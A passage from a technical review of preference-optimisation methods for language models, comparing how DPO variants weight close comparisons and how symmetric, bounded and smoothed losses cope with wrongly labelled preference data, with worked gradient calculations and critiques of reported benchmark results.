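Rho also tests partial versions of the method to find the source of the gain. DPO had a net win rate of 42–45% against the base model before preference training. Reweighting only the wide-gap pairs raised this to 48–52%, and reweighting only the pairs below the threshold raised it to 80–83%. Rho concludes that learning aggressively from subtle preferences matters most. However, the second version also keeps the near-zero weights for pairs whose labels the reward model contradicts, so the benefit could come from filtering out doubtful labels. A run that dropped those pairs and left the other weights unchanged would help to settle this, but Rho reports none. The reward model scored the pairs it had trained on, so it probably contradicted fewer labels than it would have on new data, which counts against the filtering explanation.

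Tuning also accounts for part of the gain. With β fixed at 0.1 and greedy decoding, MADPO's net win rate against the base model rose from 39% at c_max = 2 to 59% at c_max = 6. The best of these settings was still about 20 points below the tuned version that reweighted only close pairs.

Returning the weight to 1 at −h₀ prevents extreme weights. In the example above, a pair with a gap of −12 would otherwise get a weight of about 77,000. Rho turned off gradient clipping and flipped the labels of pairs with large gaps until flipped pairs made up 30% of the training data. Gradients grew by orders of magnitude in the uncapped version but stayed close to DPO's in MADPO. A drawback of this safeguard is that MADPO ignores labels that mildly contradict the reward model but gives full weight to those that contradict it most strongly.

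### Training only on the smallest implicit gaps

A developer can also favour hard pairs by discarding the rest. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) ranked pairs by their implicit reward gap under a Llama 3 model already trained with DPO, kept the 10% with the smallest gaps, and trained other models on this subset.

They describe the selected pairs as boundary cases where the model is uncertain. But they rank by the signed gap, so a pair at −5 counts as smaller than a pair at 0. The subset therefore starts with the pairs on which the scoring model disagrees most with the label. This fits one of their two arguments, that small gaps give large gradients, because DPO's weight σ(−z) keeps rising as z falls. Their other argument, that uncertain pairs carry the most information, would support choosing gaps near zero on either side.

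The subset may contain few boundary cases. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a Mistral model trained with SimPO had a margin below −0.37 on a tenth of the pairs in UltraFeedback, one of the four datasets that Qi and colleagues used. If the Llama model's margins have a similar spread, it gets every pair in the smallest 10% wrong.

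Qi and colleagues used the subsets to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with DPO and tested it on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Length-controlled win rate (%) | Smallest gaps, 10% | Random 10% | SDPO, 10% | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP, 385,000 human-labelled pairs | 17.9 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
| Skywork, 77,000 pairs | 20.6 | 19.6 | 17.5 | 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback, 61,000 pairs | 18.4 | 17.5 | 16.7 | 18.4 |
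| RLHFlow, 100,000 pairs | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 | 18.7 |

The random subset is the fairest baseline, since on Skywork even random pairs beat the full dataset. Pairs with the smallest gaps score 0.9 to 1.3 points higher than the random subset on every dataset. Each difference is within sampling error for 805 prompts, though all four favour the smallest gaps.

Gao and colleagues took the opposing view in 2025, warning of hidden risks in difficult examples. Their method, SDPO, selects pairs with large margins on which the reward model is confident. In this comparison, it matched the random subset on SHP and did worse on the other three datasets.

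Qi and colleagues also trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma reward models on the same subsets. On RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model prefers the better of two responses, models trained on the pairs with the smallest gaps scored higher than those trained on a random subset for all four datasets, but lower than those trained on the full data for three. The largest drop was on Skywork, where accuracy on reasoning was 61% with the smallest gaps and 84% with the full data. On difficult chat questions, the smallest gaps gave higher accuracy, at 78% compared with 69% for the full data. A random subset reached only 63% on reasoning, so most of the drop there came from having less data.

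Their test of subset sizes on SHP gives some support to the warning about hard pairs:

| Share of SHP kept, smallest gaps first | RewardBench accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 5% | 62.8 |
| 10% | 70.6 |
| 15% | 71.1 |
| 30% | 69.8 |
| 100% | 70.1 |

The poor result at 5% is more likely to come from bad labels than from a shortage of data. That subset has about 19,000 pairs, three times as many as the UltraFeedback subset that gave 73% accuracy. The SHP pairs with the most negative gaps may include many bad labels, which the next 5% of pairs dilute. The study did not include a random 5% subset, which would have tested this explanation.

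### Lower targets for doubtful pairs

By contrast, Sun and colleagues treat a small implicit gap as a sign that the label may be wrong, and their method, γ-PO, sets a lower target margin for such pairs. The loss is −log σ(g − γᵢ), where g is the current gap between the two implicit rewards and γᵢ is the pair's target margin. In each batch, γ-PO first sets the targets by minimising this loss over γᵢ, plus a penalty for unequal targets. Lowering a target always reduces the loss, and does so fastest for pairs with small gaps, so these pairs end up with the lowest targets.

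Changing the target γᵢ has little effect on the weight of close pairs, because the gradient weight, σ(γᵢ − g), is already near its maximum when a pair's gap g is far below its target. For Llama 3 8B, the targets ran from about 2.75 to 4.5. Lowering the target from 3.5 to 2.75 reduces the weight of a pair with no gap from 0.97 to 0.94. Raising the target from 3.5 to 4.5 increases the weight of a pair with a gap of 8 from 0.011 to 0.029. In relative terms, γ-PO mainly adds weight to pairs that the model already ranks well.

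For Mistral 7B, varying the target between pairs hardly changes their weights. The targets lay between about 0.23 and 0.28, and the logistic function's slope never exceeds 1/4, so moving a pair's target across the whole range changes the pair's weight by at most about 0.0125.

Sun and colleagues generated five responses per UltraFeedback prompt with each base model, scored them with a reward model, and paired the best with the worst. Adding γ-PO to SimPO improved the results on every model. Arena-Hard, the second benchmark below, has 500 difficult prompts:

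| Win rate (%) | AlpacaEval 2, SimPO | AlpacaEval 2, with γ-PO | Arena-Hard, SimPO | Arena-Hard, with γ-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 54.3 | 55.4 | 31.5 | 37.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 29.3 | 31.2 | 20.7 | 22.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.9 | 72.0 | 55.3 | 62.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 33.3 | 39.0 | 59.0 | 64.8 |

(The AlpacaEval figures adjust for length.)

The Mistral gains of about 2 points on each benchmark are hard to attribute to a change of at most 0.0125 in the weights. They may reflect variation between runs or differences in tuning. On Qwen, a label-noise correction that treats all pairs alike raised the AlpacaEval score to 38.8%, so adjusting each pair separately added almost nothing there.

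The experiments with deliberately wrong labels also give little support to the proposed mechanism. If γ-PO works by protecting the model from doubtful labels, its advantage should grow as more labels are wrong. On Mistral, its average lead over SimPO across the benchmark scores was 2.1 points with the original labels, 1.4 points after Sun and colleagues flipped 10% of them, and 1.6 points after they flipped 20%.

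A later rerun by another group found no consistent benefit from γ-PO. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, added γ-PO to DPO on the HelpSteer3 dataset and used a reward model to judge it against plain DPO. On 800 prompts, γ-PO won 54.6% of the time with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 49.8% with an 8-billion-parameter one. They did not tune the earlier methods exhaustively, which clearly matters, because β-DPO slightly outperformed DPO in Sun and colleagues' experiments but won only 8.7% of comparisons in the rerun with the larger model, where its responses were more than twice as long.

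Other methods adjust training near or beyond the ranking boundary without singling out doubtful labels. RePO drops pairs past its threshold, whereas γ-PO gives such pairs more weight. SLIME's formula behaves like a hinge just beyond the boundary, so its benchmark results cannot show whether concentrating training there helps.

### Targets based on how strongly people prefer a response

Khorasani and colleagues use human judgements of closeness in their own method. HelpSteer3 records how strongly annotators preferred the chosen response, on a scale from 1 to 3. The loss sets a target in proportion to this strength k and divides the difference by a scale q, which depends on the prompt:

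log(1 + exp(−(βρ − ak)/q))

The target is a constant a for a slight preference and 3a for a strong one. The gradient weight is σ((ak − βρ)/q)/q, which equals 1/(2q) when a pair is exactly at its target. The scale q can range from 1/2 to 2, so it alone can change the weight at the target by a factor of four.

Khorasani and colleagues learn the scale, q, before the final training run. They split the prompts into five groups and train five trial models, each on four of the groups. Each trial model then computes margins for the group it did not train on. A small network learns to predict q from the prompt and tends to assign a larger q where these margins fall short of their targets, which makes training on those prompts gentler near the target. A shortfall could mean that people disagree about the prompt or that the task is hard for the model, and Khorasani and colleagues stress that the fitted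 scale does not distinguish these causes.

The best version also divides each response's log-ratio by its length. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the win rates against DPO on 800 prompts separate the contributions of the scale and the length adjustment:

| Win rate against DPO (%) | Same scale for all prompts | Learned scale |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-response log-ratios | 54.8 | 55.8 |
| Log-ratios per token | 56.6 | 65.3 |

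All four versions have smaller targets for weaker preferences. With whole-response log-ratios and a constant scale, these targets gave a small gain on the larger model and none on the 1-billion-parameter model, where the win rate was 50.6%. Most of the larger model's improvement came from combining the learned scale with the length adjustment. On the smaller model, the learned scale raised the win rate to 55.9% without the length adjustment. All these figures come from a single training seed.

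Plain DPO has no target margin, so the comparison both introduces targets and makes them depend on the strength of the preference. The small gain could come from either change, so it does not show that close pairs should have smaller targets. A baseline that gives every pair the same target, equal to the average, would isolate the second change.

### When the rewards are exact

In some problems a computer can calculate the reward exactly, so even a tiny gap correctly shows which response is better. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* studies non-language tasks of this kind. In the orienteering problem, for example, a solver chooses which places to visit within a travel budget to collect the largest total prize. The model proposes many solutions, and training compares them in pairs.

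Ordinary preference optimisation treats a pair with rewards 0.01 apart like a pair with rewards 10 apart. The proposed method, RWPO, multiplies the loss on each pair by

1 + λ · (reward gap / average gap in the batch)

If the average gap is 5 and λ = 1, the two pairs have weights of 1.002 and 3. The near tie therefore keeps roughly its ordinary weight, and the pair whose gap is a thousand times larger counts only about three times as much.

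The version used in the main experiments also trains on the reverse of each comparison, always with a weight of 1. The gradients from the original and reversed comparisons cancel when the scaled margin equals the logarithm of the weight above. In the example, this is 0.002 for the near tie and 1.1 for the pair with a gap of 10. The model therefore learns a margin close to zero for near ties, even though every label is correct.

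On orienteering problems with 100 places, the size used for training, the weighting made almost no difference. The average prize was 33.26 with ordinary preference optimisation and 33.29 with RWPO. On larger problems, without further training, the gap was enormous:

| Average total prize | Ordinary preference optimisation | RWPO | Compass, a conventional solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 places | 35.7 | 74.9 | 81.1 |
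| 1,000 places | 41.2 | 99.6 | 115.7 |
| 2,000 places | 49.0 | 134.6 | 166.7 |

The advantage was less consistent elsewhere. In one variant of the travelling salesperson problem with uncertain prizes, ordinary preference optimisation was slightly better with 500 places and much worse with 2,000. These results also come from using the gap-based weights together with the reversed comparisons, which limit how confident the model becomes about any pair. Training curves for a version with only the weights suggest that the reversed comparisons help keep training stable.

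These results show that a model can learn too strong a preference for one side of a near tie, which is another reason besides label noise to reduce the influence of close pairs. The experiment provides little evidence on whether close pairs help a language model, because nobody can compute the true reward of an essay, and the largest gains appeared on problem sizes outside the training data.

### Requiring a wider rating gap

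The simplest way to reduce the influence of close comparisons is to leave them out. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, tested several cut-offs in an iterative form of DPO called Direct Nash Optimization. In each of three rounds, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model wrote several responses per prompt. GPT-4o rated them from 0 to 6, along with a response of its own, and training used only pairs whose ratings differed by at least a set amount:

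| Minimum rating gap | Pairs | Average rating of rejected responses | AlpacaEval 2 win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 3.70 | 36.6 |
| 2 | 55,402 | 3.39 | 37.7 |
| 3 | 24,926 | 2.01 | 39.0 |
| 4 | 13,575 | 1.42 | 37.4 |
| 5 | 1,815 | 0.92 | 38.1 |

(The win rates are against GPT-4o and adjust for length. The model scored 31.7% before training.)

The strictest cut-off removed almost 99% of the pairs, and the win rate did not fall. However, the cut-off also reduced the number of updates. With 32 pairs per update, 1,815 pairs give about 57 updates and 148,764 pairs give up to about 4,600, not counting pairs replayed from earlier rounds. Close comparisons might add nothing, or training might have needed only a few dozen updates of any kind. Training on a random sample of 1,815 pairs from the largest set would help to distinguish these explanations.

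Raising the cut-off also changed the content of the pairs. The chosen responses had average ratings between 5.8 and 6.0 at every cut-off, but the rejected ones went from mediocre to very poor. Each set with a higher cut-off is roughly a subset of the previous one, so no run trained on close pairs alone. The 2.4-point spread comes from single runs, and the raw win rates have standard errors of up to 1.9 points.

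A wider rating gap doesn't give a pair a larger initial weight because, as Tsai and colleagues point out, every pair begins each round at z = 0. The cut-off affects the first update only through the choice of responses and the gradients of their log-probabilities. The same applies to the subset with the smallest implicit gaps, because those gaps come from the Llama 3 model that scored the pairs, not the model in training.

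### Separating ambiguous labels from difficult pairs

The recommendations do conflict, as two kinds of pair show. In one, people agree on the better response but the language model ranks the pair incorrectly. In the other, people are evenly split but the model favours the recorded winner by a wide margin. If reward-model scores and ratings follow people's preferences, the methods treat these pairs as follows:

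| Method | People agree, model is wrong | People are split, model has a wide lead |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest implicit gaps | Keeps it | Drops it |
| γ-PO | Lowers the target | Raises the target |
| MADPO | Keeps or reduces its weight | Exaggerates the preference, or nearly drops the pair |
| Targets by preference strength | Sets a high target | Sets a low target |
| RWPO | Adds weight | Adds almost no weight |
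| Minimum rating gap | Keeps it | Drops it |

Qi et al. and Sun et al. both use implicit rewards, but their methods treat each pair in opposite ways. MADPO and strength-based targets also have opposite effects on pairs that people find close. The measured results conflict much less than the methods do. γ-PO hardly reduces the weight of close pairs, the smallest-gap subset may contain mostly misranked pairs, and MADPO's gain could come from discarding doubtful labels. None of these experiments isolates the effect of giving truly close pairs more or less influence.

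A better experiment would measure both properties for every pair. Ten independent verdicts per pair would be enough to tell near-unanimous preferences from even splits, and a model trained on other prompts could supply the implicit margins, as in Khorasani and colleagues' procedure. Researchers could then sort the pairs into four groups by whether they are clear or ambiguous to people and easy or hard for the model. They would train a separate copy of the same model on each group, with equal numbers of pairs, similar response lengths and the same number of updates, and test each copy on held-out pairs with near-unanimous labels. If difficulty makes a pair useful, the clear but hard pairs should give the best results. If the ambiguous and hard pairs do just as well, disagreement between people matters less than γ-PO assumes.

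Two separate training runs on the ambiguous groups would test whether noisy labels limit what a model learns from close pairs. One run would use a single recorded verdict per pair, as most datasets do, and the other would use the share of people who preferred each response. If the second run did better, that would mean close pairs are useful but one verdict is too noisy. If both runs did badly, the model would have little to learn from close pairs even with accurate labels.

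HelpSteer3 has individual verdicts but is not ideal for this purpose because lone dissenters seem to be rare. Khorasani and colleagues examined a sample of 2,467 pairs with about three annotators each, and their figures imply that only around 120 pairs, or 5%, had a lone dissenter. The Reddit summaries in Rho's experiment are a more convenient place to start because they come with annotators' confidence ratings, spread almost evenly from doubtful to certain. Rho used these ratings only to choose which pairs to include. Running MADPO once with gaps from the reward model and once with gaps based on human confidence would show which kind of closeness its gains depend on.

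## Bounded and unbounded losses when labels are wrong

Labels are also sometimes wrong on pairs where one response is clearly better. A rater may misread the prompt, click the wrong button or believe a confident false answer. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites studies that estimate noise in preference data at 20–40%, which includes ambiguous verdicts as well as plain errors.

Suppose a model correctly puts the better response ahead by a scaled margin of 3, but the label names the worse one. The loss then receives z = −3, as if the model had made a bad mistake. Under the logistic loss, it takes 20 correct labels on pairs with the same true margin to offset the gradient from this wrong one. Under the exponential loss, it takes 403. Under IPO's squared loss, no number of correctly labelled pairs at z = 3 can offset it, because the loss reduces their margins too. Under the sigmoid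 loss, one correct label is enough.

### The symmetry condition

Ghosh and colleagues proved that random flips leave the best model unchanged if the loss satisfies

φ(z) + φ(−z) = K for every z

where K is a constant. Suppose each label is wrong with the same probability ε, below one half. A pair with true margin z then has a loss of φ(z) with probability 1 − ε and φ(−z) with probability ε. Its expected loss is

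(1 − ε)φ(z) + εφ(−z) = (1 − ε)φ(z) + ε(K − φ(z)) = (1 − 2ε)φ(z) + εK

Averaging over the data gives the expected loss with noisy labels, or noisy risk:

noisy risk = (1 − 2ε) × clean risk + εK

The last term does not depend on the model, and 1 − 2ε is positive, so the model with the lowest clean risk also has the lowest noisy risk. On average, the noisy gradient is 1 − 2ε times the clean gradient, so flips slow training without changing its direction. At ε = 0.4, only a fifth of the clean gradient remains.

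| Loss | φ(z) + φ(−z) | z = 0 | z = 3 | z = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | σ(−z) + σ(z) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ramp, τ = 1 | Two points on the ramp, equally far from its middle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unhinged | (1 − z) + (1 + z) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Savage | σ(−z)² + σ(z)² | 0.5 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Logistic | log(1 + exp(−z)) + log(1 + exp(z)) | 1.39 | 3.10 | 10.00 |

Symmetric losses need not be bounded: the unhinged loss falls without limit as z grows. The Savage loss is bounded but not symmetric.

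For the logistic loss, φ(−z) exceeds φ(z) by z, so label flips at rate ε add εz to the expected loss on each pair, which penalises a large lead for the better response. The average gradient weight becomes σ(−z) − ε, and the lead settles at log((1 − ε)/ε) even if careful raters would be unanimous. This lead is 2.2 with 10% flips and 0.41 with 40%.

If the better response truly wins a share q of comparisons, flipping labels at rate ε changes the recorded share to q + (1 − 2q)ε, which is smaller than q but still above one half. With unlimited data, a model flexible enough to fit every pair separately would therefore learn the right order under the logistic loss too. A symmetric loss helps when pairs share parameters, because fitting one pair then reduces accuracy on another. The theorem does not cover a model that memorises individual wrong labels.

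Symmetry isn't necessary either, since Ghosh and colleagues note an earlier proof that the squared loss, which isn't symmetric, tolerates uniform flips. If margins are linear in the model's parameters, flips multiply every margin at the minimum by 1 − 2ε and leave the order of every pair unchanged. So IPO's large weight on a flipped pair doesn't by itself show that IPO is fragile, though a language model's margins are only roughly linear, and only near its reference model.

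### Smoothing the label instead of the loss

Label smoothing keeps the logistic loss and changes the label. It treats a recorded win as a win with probability 1 − ε and a defeat with probability ε:

−(1 − ε) log σ(z) − ε log σ(−z)

This is conservative DPO, or cDPO. As Yao, Yuan and Chen (2025) note in *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints*, TRL's DPO loss includes the option, with ε = 0 as the default. The gradient weight is

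(1 − ε)σ(−z) − εσ(z) = σ(−z) − ε

With label smoothing at ε = 0.1, the gradient weight is zero at z = 2.2 and negative beyond that, so training reduces any larger margin. This limits the margin that any label can produce, but a badly misranked pair keeps most of its weight. At z = −5, smoothing lowers the weight only from 0.993 to 0.893. The sigmoid loss never reduces a positive margin, but it cuts the weight at z = −5 to 0.007, so a label that contradicts a large margin has little effect on training.

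Under plain DPO, randomly flipping labels at rate ε also produces an average weight of σ(−z) − ε. Setting cDPO's ε to the flip rate therefore shrinks the margins a second time. The average weight on flipped data becomes σ(−z) − 2ε(1 − ε), and the margin settles at 1.5 instead of plain DPO's 2.2 with 10% flips, or at 0.08 instead of 0.41 with 40%. Liang and colleagues find that cDPO is fully noise-tolerant only at ε = 0.5, where every margin settles at zero and the model learns nothing from the labels.

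Another variant, rDPO, corrects for the flips. It minimises

((1 − ε)φ(z) − εφ(−z)) / (1 − 2ε)

which equals the clean loss on average if ε is the true flip rate. With the logistic loss, its weight is σ(−z) + ε/(1 − 2ε), so it adds a constant where cDPO subtracts one. The developer has to know ε, and the correction makes individual updates large. At ε = 0.4, each label pushes with a weight between 2 and 3 to produce an average push of at most 1. On a pair with a single verdict, the loss also falls without limit as the model's margin grows in the direction of that verdict, even if the verdict is wrong.

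### ROPO: a mixture of the two losses, with filtering

Liang and colleagues built ROPO on a weighted sum of the logistic and sigmoid losses:

4α/(1 + α)² · [log(1 + exp(−z)) + α · σ(−z)]

They set α = 14 in their main experiments, so the sigmoid part dominates. The gradient weight peaks at 1 just below z = 0 and levels off at about 0.25 for bad mistakes:

| Gradient weight | z = −5 | z = 0 | z = 2.2 | z = 5 |
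|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | 0.993 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.007 |
| cDPO, ε = 0.1 | 0.893 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.093 |
| rDPO, ε = 0.1 | 1.118 | 0.625 | 0.22 | 0.132 |
| ROPO, α = 14 | 0.270 | 0.996 | 0.34 | 0.025 |
| Sigmoid | 0.007 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.007 |

The logistic part makes the mixture unbounded and asymmetric, so the mixture does not fully meet the conditions of the noise theorem. Liang and colleagues keep the logistic part because it leads to less extreme preferences, which might protect minority views, and because large weights on mistakes may help when labels are clean.

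ROPO alternates training with a filtering step that drops the 20% of pairs with the highest loss. For each dropped pair, the model writes new responses. ROPO treats the new responses as worse than the originals and adds the resulting pair with the lowest loss to the dataset.

Liang and colleagues argue that the logistic loss is poor at exposing flipped labels. When 30% of labels are flipped and 60% of raters agree on a pair, the model's predicted probabilities must be within 4 percentage points of their optimum to guarantee that correct labels have lower losses than wrong ones. With the sigmoid loss, they need only be within 50 points. But both losses fall steadily as z rises, so for a given model they rank the pairs identically and would drop the same 20%. Any advantage must come from the margins that training with each loss produces. After training on Reddit summaries, flipped labels made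 up 60% of the highest-loss pairs under ROPO and about 34% under DPO.

An experiment with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model shows what each component adds. Liang and colleagues flipped labels in UltraFeedback at random, and GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers with those of an older OpenAI model:

| AlpacaEval win rate (%) | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6 | 86.2 | 82.7 |
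| ROPO's loss alone | 89.2 | 87.6 | 86.3 |
| With filtering | 89.4 | 88.2 | 88.1 |
| With filtering and new responses | 91.1 | 88.6 | 87.7 |

The paper calls filtering the most effective component, but when 40% of the labels are flipped, changing the loss adds 3.7 points and filtering adds 1.7. Without added label flips, the new loss scores lower than DPO, but that comparison is not controlled because the DPO score comes from a published model that another group trained.

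ROPO's lead was much larger on Reddit summaries, at 16 points for Mistral even without added label flips. Liang and colleagues take this as a sign that the original labels contain many errors. The new responses could also explain the lead, since Tang and colleagues found that fresh responses help regardless of noise.

### Unequal flip rates

Raters can also err more often in one direction. Nishimori and colleagues give the example of an annotator who favours GPT-4's responses over GPT-3's regardless of quality. They write ε_p for the flip rate when the first response is truly preferred and ε_n for the flip rate when the second is.

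Their argument starts from the fact that swapping the two responses and reversing the label leaves the loss unchanged. A developer can therefore imagine swapping a random half of the pairs. If the first response is truly preferred in a share π_p of the pairs, both kinds of label now have the same overall flip rate:

π_p · ε_p + (1 − π_p) · ε_n

With π_p = 0.8, ε_p = 0 and ε_n = 0.5, that rate is 10%. Nishimori and colleagues then apply the result for equal rates and conclude that symmetric losses also tolerate unequal rates.

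This step has a gap because the swap equalises only the average flip rate of the two kinds of label, while the theorem needs the same rate for every pair. Suppose GPT-4's response truly wins 45% of comparisons, and a biased rater records 40% of GPT-3's wins as defeats. GPT-4's response then wins 67% of the recorded comparisons, and no choice of loss can recover the true order from those labels alone. The extension does work for a rater who favours whichever response comes first if the order is random, because each response then benefits equally often. For unequal rates in general, Ghosh and colleagues require the developer to know both rates and reweight the loss accordingly.

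### Testing symmetric losses

Nishimori and colleagues first tested the losses on pictures of handwritten digits. A small network had to give larger digits higher rewards. It learned from 10,000 pairs with Bradley–Terry labels, of which the researchers then flipped a fixed share:

| Share of test pairs ranked correctly (%) | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 89.8 | 73.9 | 58.3 |
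| Hinge | 89.4 | 74.5 | 57.6 |
| Unhinged | 77.7 | 74.0 | 61.6 |
| Ramp | 92.2 | 86.8 | 70.8 |
| Sigmoid | 91.2 | 85.6 | 68.8 |

The unhinged loss is symmetric, like the ramp and sigmoid losses, but it did far worse, so symmetry alone doesn't explain their success. The ramp and sigmoid losses also give badly misranked pairs little or no weight, whereas the unhinged loss weights all pairs equally. The network made 100 passes through the data, enough to memorise many wrong labels, which would account for the steep decline in performance with the logistic loss.

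In the language-model test, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model made a single pass through 20,000 pairs. GPT-4o-mini compared its answers with reference responses. The researchers told cDPO and rDPO the true flip rate, and used only ROPO's loss, without filtering:

| Win rate (%) | Helpful and Harmless, no flips | Helpful and Harmless, 40% flipped | UltraFeedback, no flips | UltraFeedback, 40% flipped |
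|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5 | 79.6 | 60.3 | 55.5 |
| cDPO | 84.3 | 79.7 | 60.2 | 54.4 |
| rDPO | 84.4 | 79.7 | 60.4 | 55.2 |
| ROPO's loss | 86.3 | 81.2 | 62.9 | 58.4 |
| Ramp | 85.5 | 79.7 | 61.2 | 59.5 |
| Sigmoid | 85.8 | 82.1 | 63.3 | 60.7 |

Without added flips, DPO, cDPO and rDPO are the same loss, and their scores differ by at most 0.2 points. The sigmoid loss has clearly larger leads over DPO at 40% flips, 2.5 points on one dataset and 5.2 on the other, but more than half of each lead is already there without added flips. The original labels may contain enough errors to explain this, or the sigmoid loss may help for some other reason. The evidence for the ramp loss is more mixed, because its score on the Helpful and Harmless data fell more than DPO's when labels were flipped.

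The journal version, *On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2026), describes the method's results at high noise as competitive with or better than those of existing robust methods.

### Using doubt about individual labels

A developer who knows which labels are doubtful can treat them separately. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, present a method of this kind, DPO-PRO. It needs an estimate q of how often the first response wins, for instance from several raters or from repeated queries to a judge model. It then assumes that q may be wrong and trains on the least favourable value p that satisfies

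(p − q)² ≤ ρ_r · q(1 − q)

where ρ_r sets how much error to allow. The least favourable value always lies on the side of q that contradicts the model's current ranking. For small ρ_r and q not too close to 0 or 1, training on p amounts to adding a penalty to the DPO loss:

√(ρ_r · q(1 − q)) · |z|

This penalty is largest at q = 0.5 and shrinks as preferences become more certain. Because it has the same slope at every nonzero margin, it holds the margins of close pairs at exactly zero. With ρ_r = 0.1, this happens to every pair in which the favoured response wins less than about 65% of the time. A pair at q = 0.9 settles at a margin of 1.4 instead of 2.2. With only one label per pair, q is 0 or 1, so the penalty vanishes and DPO-PRO becomes ordinary DPO.

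The results are uneven. Kim, Verma and colleagues trained a small Phi-3 model on UltraFeedback and used a reward model to compare its answers with the chosen responses:

| Win rate (%) | No flips | 30% flipped | 60% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8 | 28.2 | 21.8 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ_r = 0.008 | 32.6 | 27.8 | 22.0 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ_r = 0.1 | 27.2 | 27.0 | 24.1 |

They write that DPO-PRO performs best at all noise levels on this measure, but it trails DPO at 30%. At 60%, most preferences are reversed, so the test favours the method that learns least from them. In a second task, a model wrote rules for allocating phone calls in a maternal health programme. Without flipped preferences, DPO-PRO scored 35.3% and DPO scored 55.0%. With 30% flipped, DPO-PRO scored 63.9% and DPO scored 45.0%. DPO-PRO's gain of almost 30 points with worse labels suggests large random variation between runs.

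*RE-PO* describes a method that estimates during training how likely each label is to be correct, and weights the pairs accordingly. With the logistic loss and one flip rate for all pairs, this kind of estimation amounts to minimising

−log[(1 − ε)σ(z) + εσ(−z)]

The formula resembles cDPO's but takes the logarithm of an average instead of averaging two logarithms. The loss can't exceed −log ε, which is 2.3 at ε = 0.1, and the weight at z = −5 is only 0.05. If ε is correct and Bradley–Terry holds, the minimum is still at the true reward gap, as it is for the Savage loss on clean labels.

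*PORT* (November 2026) weights individual tokens, since a rejected response can contain sound reasoning and a chosen one can contain errors. At each position, it ranks the chosen and rejected tokens by probability among all tokens in the batch, and reduces the weight if the rejected token ranks higher. In tests on safety data with 40% of labels flipped at random, PORT's win rate was 65.9%, against 53.4% for DPO.

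With the published settings, PORT's weights lie between 1.1 and 2.0, a narrower range than its description suggests. Because they all exceed 1, PORT also multiplies whole margins by roughly 1.5, much like raising β by 50%. The comparison with DPO does not separate this effect from the benefit of weighting some tokens more than others.

### What a bounded loss gives up

A large negative margin can mean that either the label or the model is wrong. In both cases, the sigmoid loss gives a pair at z = −5 almost no weight, while the logistic loss gives it a gradient 149 times as large. If the label is right, the sigmoid loss therefore barely corrects a large model error.

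The sigmoid loss can be much slower than the logistic loss to raise a very negative margin. If the two losses are scaled to give equal weights at z = 0, and plain gradient descent trains on a single pair whose two response gradients stay fixed, raising the margin from z = −5 to 0 takes 13 times as long under the sigmoid loss. From z = −10, it takes about 1,000 times as long. DPO pairs start at zero, so a pair gets that far down only if updates for other pairs lower its margin. This can happen to a rare exception, such as a prompt that calls for a one-word answer in a dataset where raters usually prefer detail. Such a pair is correctly labelled but has a margin like that of a pair whose label was flipped.

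The noise theorem concerns the best model, but gradient descent may not find that model when the loss is non-convex. Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, which starts at 0. Three correctly labelled pairs have margin θ, and a mislabelled fourth has margin −5θ. The total sigmoid loss approaches its lowest value, 1, as θ grows, and any positive θ ranks the three correct pairs properly. At the start, however, the fourth pair's gradient outweighs the other three combined. Training therefore moves θ down and stops at about −0.3, with a total loss of 1.9 and all three correct pairs misranked. The logistic loss also misranks them, but it does so at its global minimum. Bounded losses also have weaker guarantees that a low loss means a correct ranking.

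Whether this protection does more good than harm depends largely on how accurate the model is at large margins. Suppose the model favours the true winner by at least 5 on 20% of pairs and the true loser by at least 5 on 1%. If 10% of labels are then flipped at random, about 69% of the pairs with recorded margins of −5 or below have wrong labels, so it is sensible to ignore them. If a weaker model has 5% of pairs in the first group and 3% in the second, only 16% of those labels are wrong, and the sigmoid loss would mostly suppress useful corrections.

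The balance also shifts during training. According to *PORT*, reducing the weight of suspect pairs lowers the bias from uniform flips only if the flip rate exceeds the average of σ(−z) over correctly labelled pairs. That average is 1/2 at the start, so reducing weights removes more signal than noise. The condition holds once typical margins pass about 2.2 with 10% flips, or about 0.4 with 40% flips.

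Repeated passes through the data increase the risk from wrong labels. With 20% of the labels flipped on Reddit summaries, Liang and colleagues' Llama 2 model trained with DPO won 42.4% of comparisons after one pass and 39.2% after three. With ROPO, the win rate rose from 58.4% to 78.0%, though its filtering and new responses contributed to that gain.

Deliberate attacks need a different defence. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks (2026)* considers an attacker who can flip a limited number of labels. A flip shifts the logistic loss's gradient coefficient by 1 at any margin, so the damage in the paper's simplified model depends on how much the two responses' features differ, not on the model's current ranking. The defence drops the pairs with the greatest potential impact. Its error bounds distinguish the bias caused by dropping correctly labelled pairs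 from the bias caused by the flipped pairs that remain.

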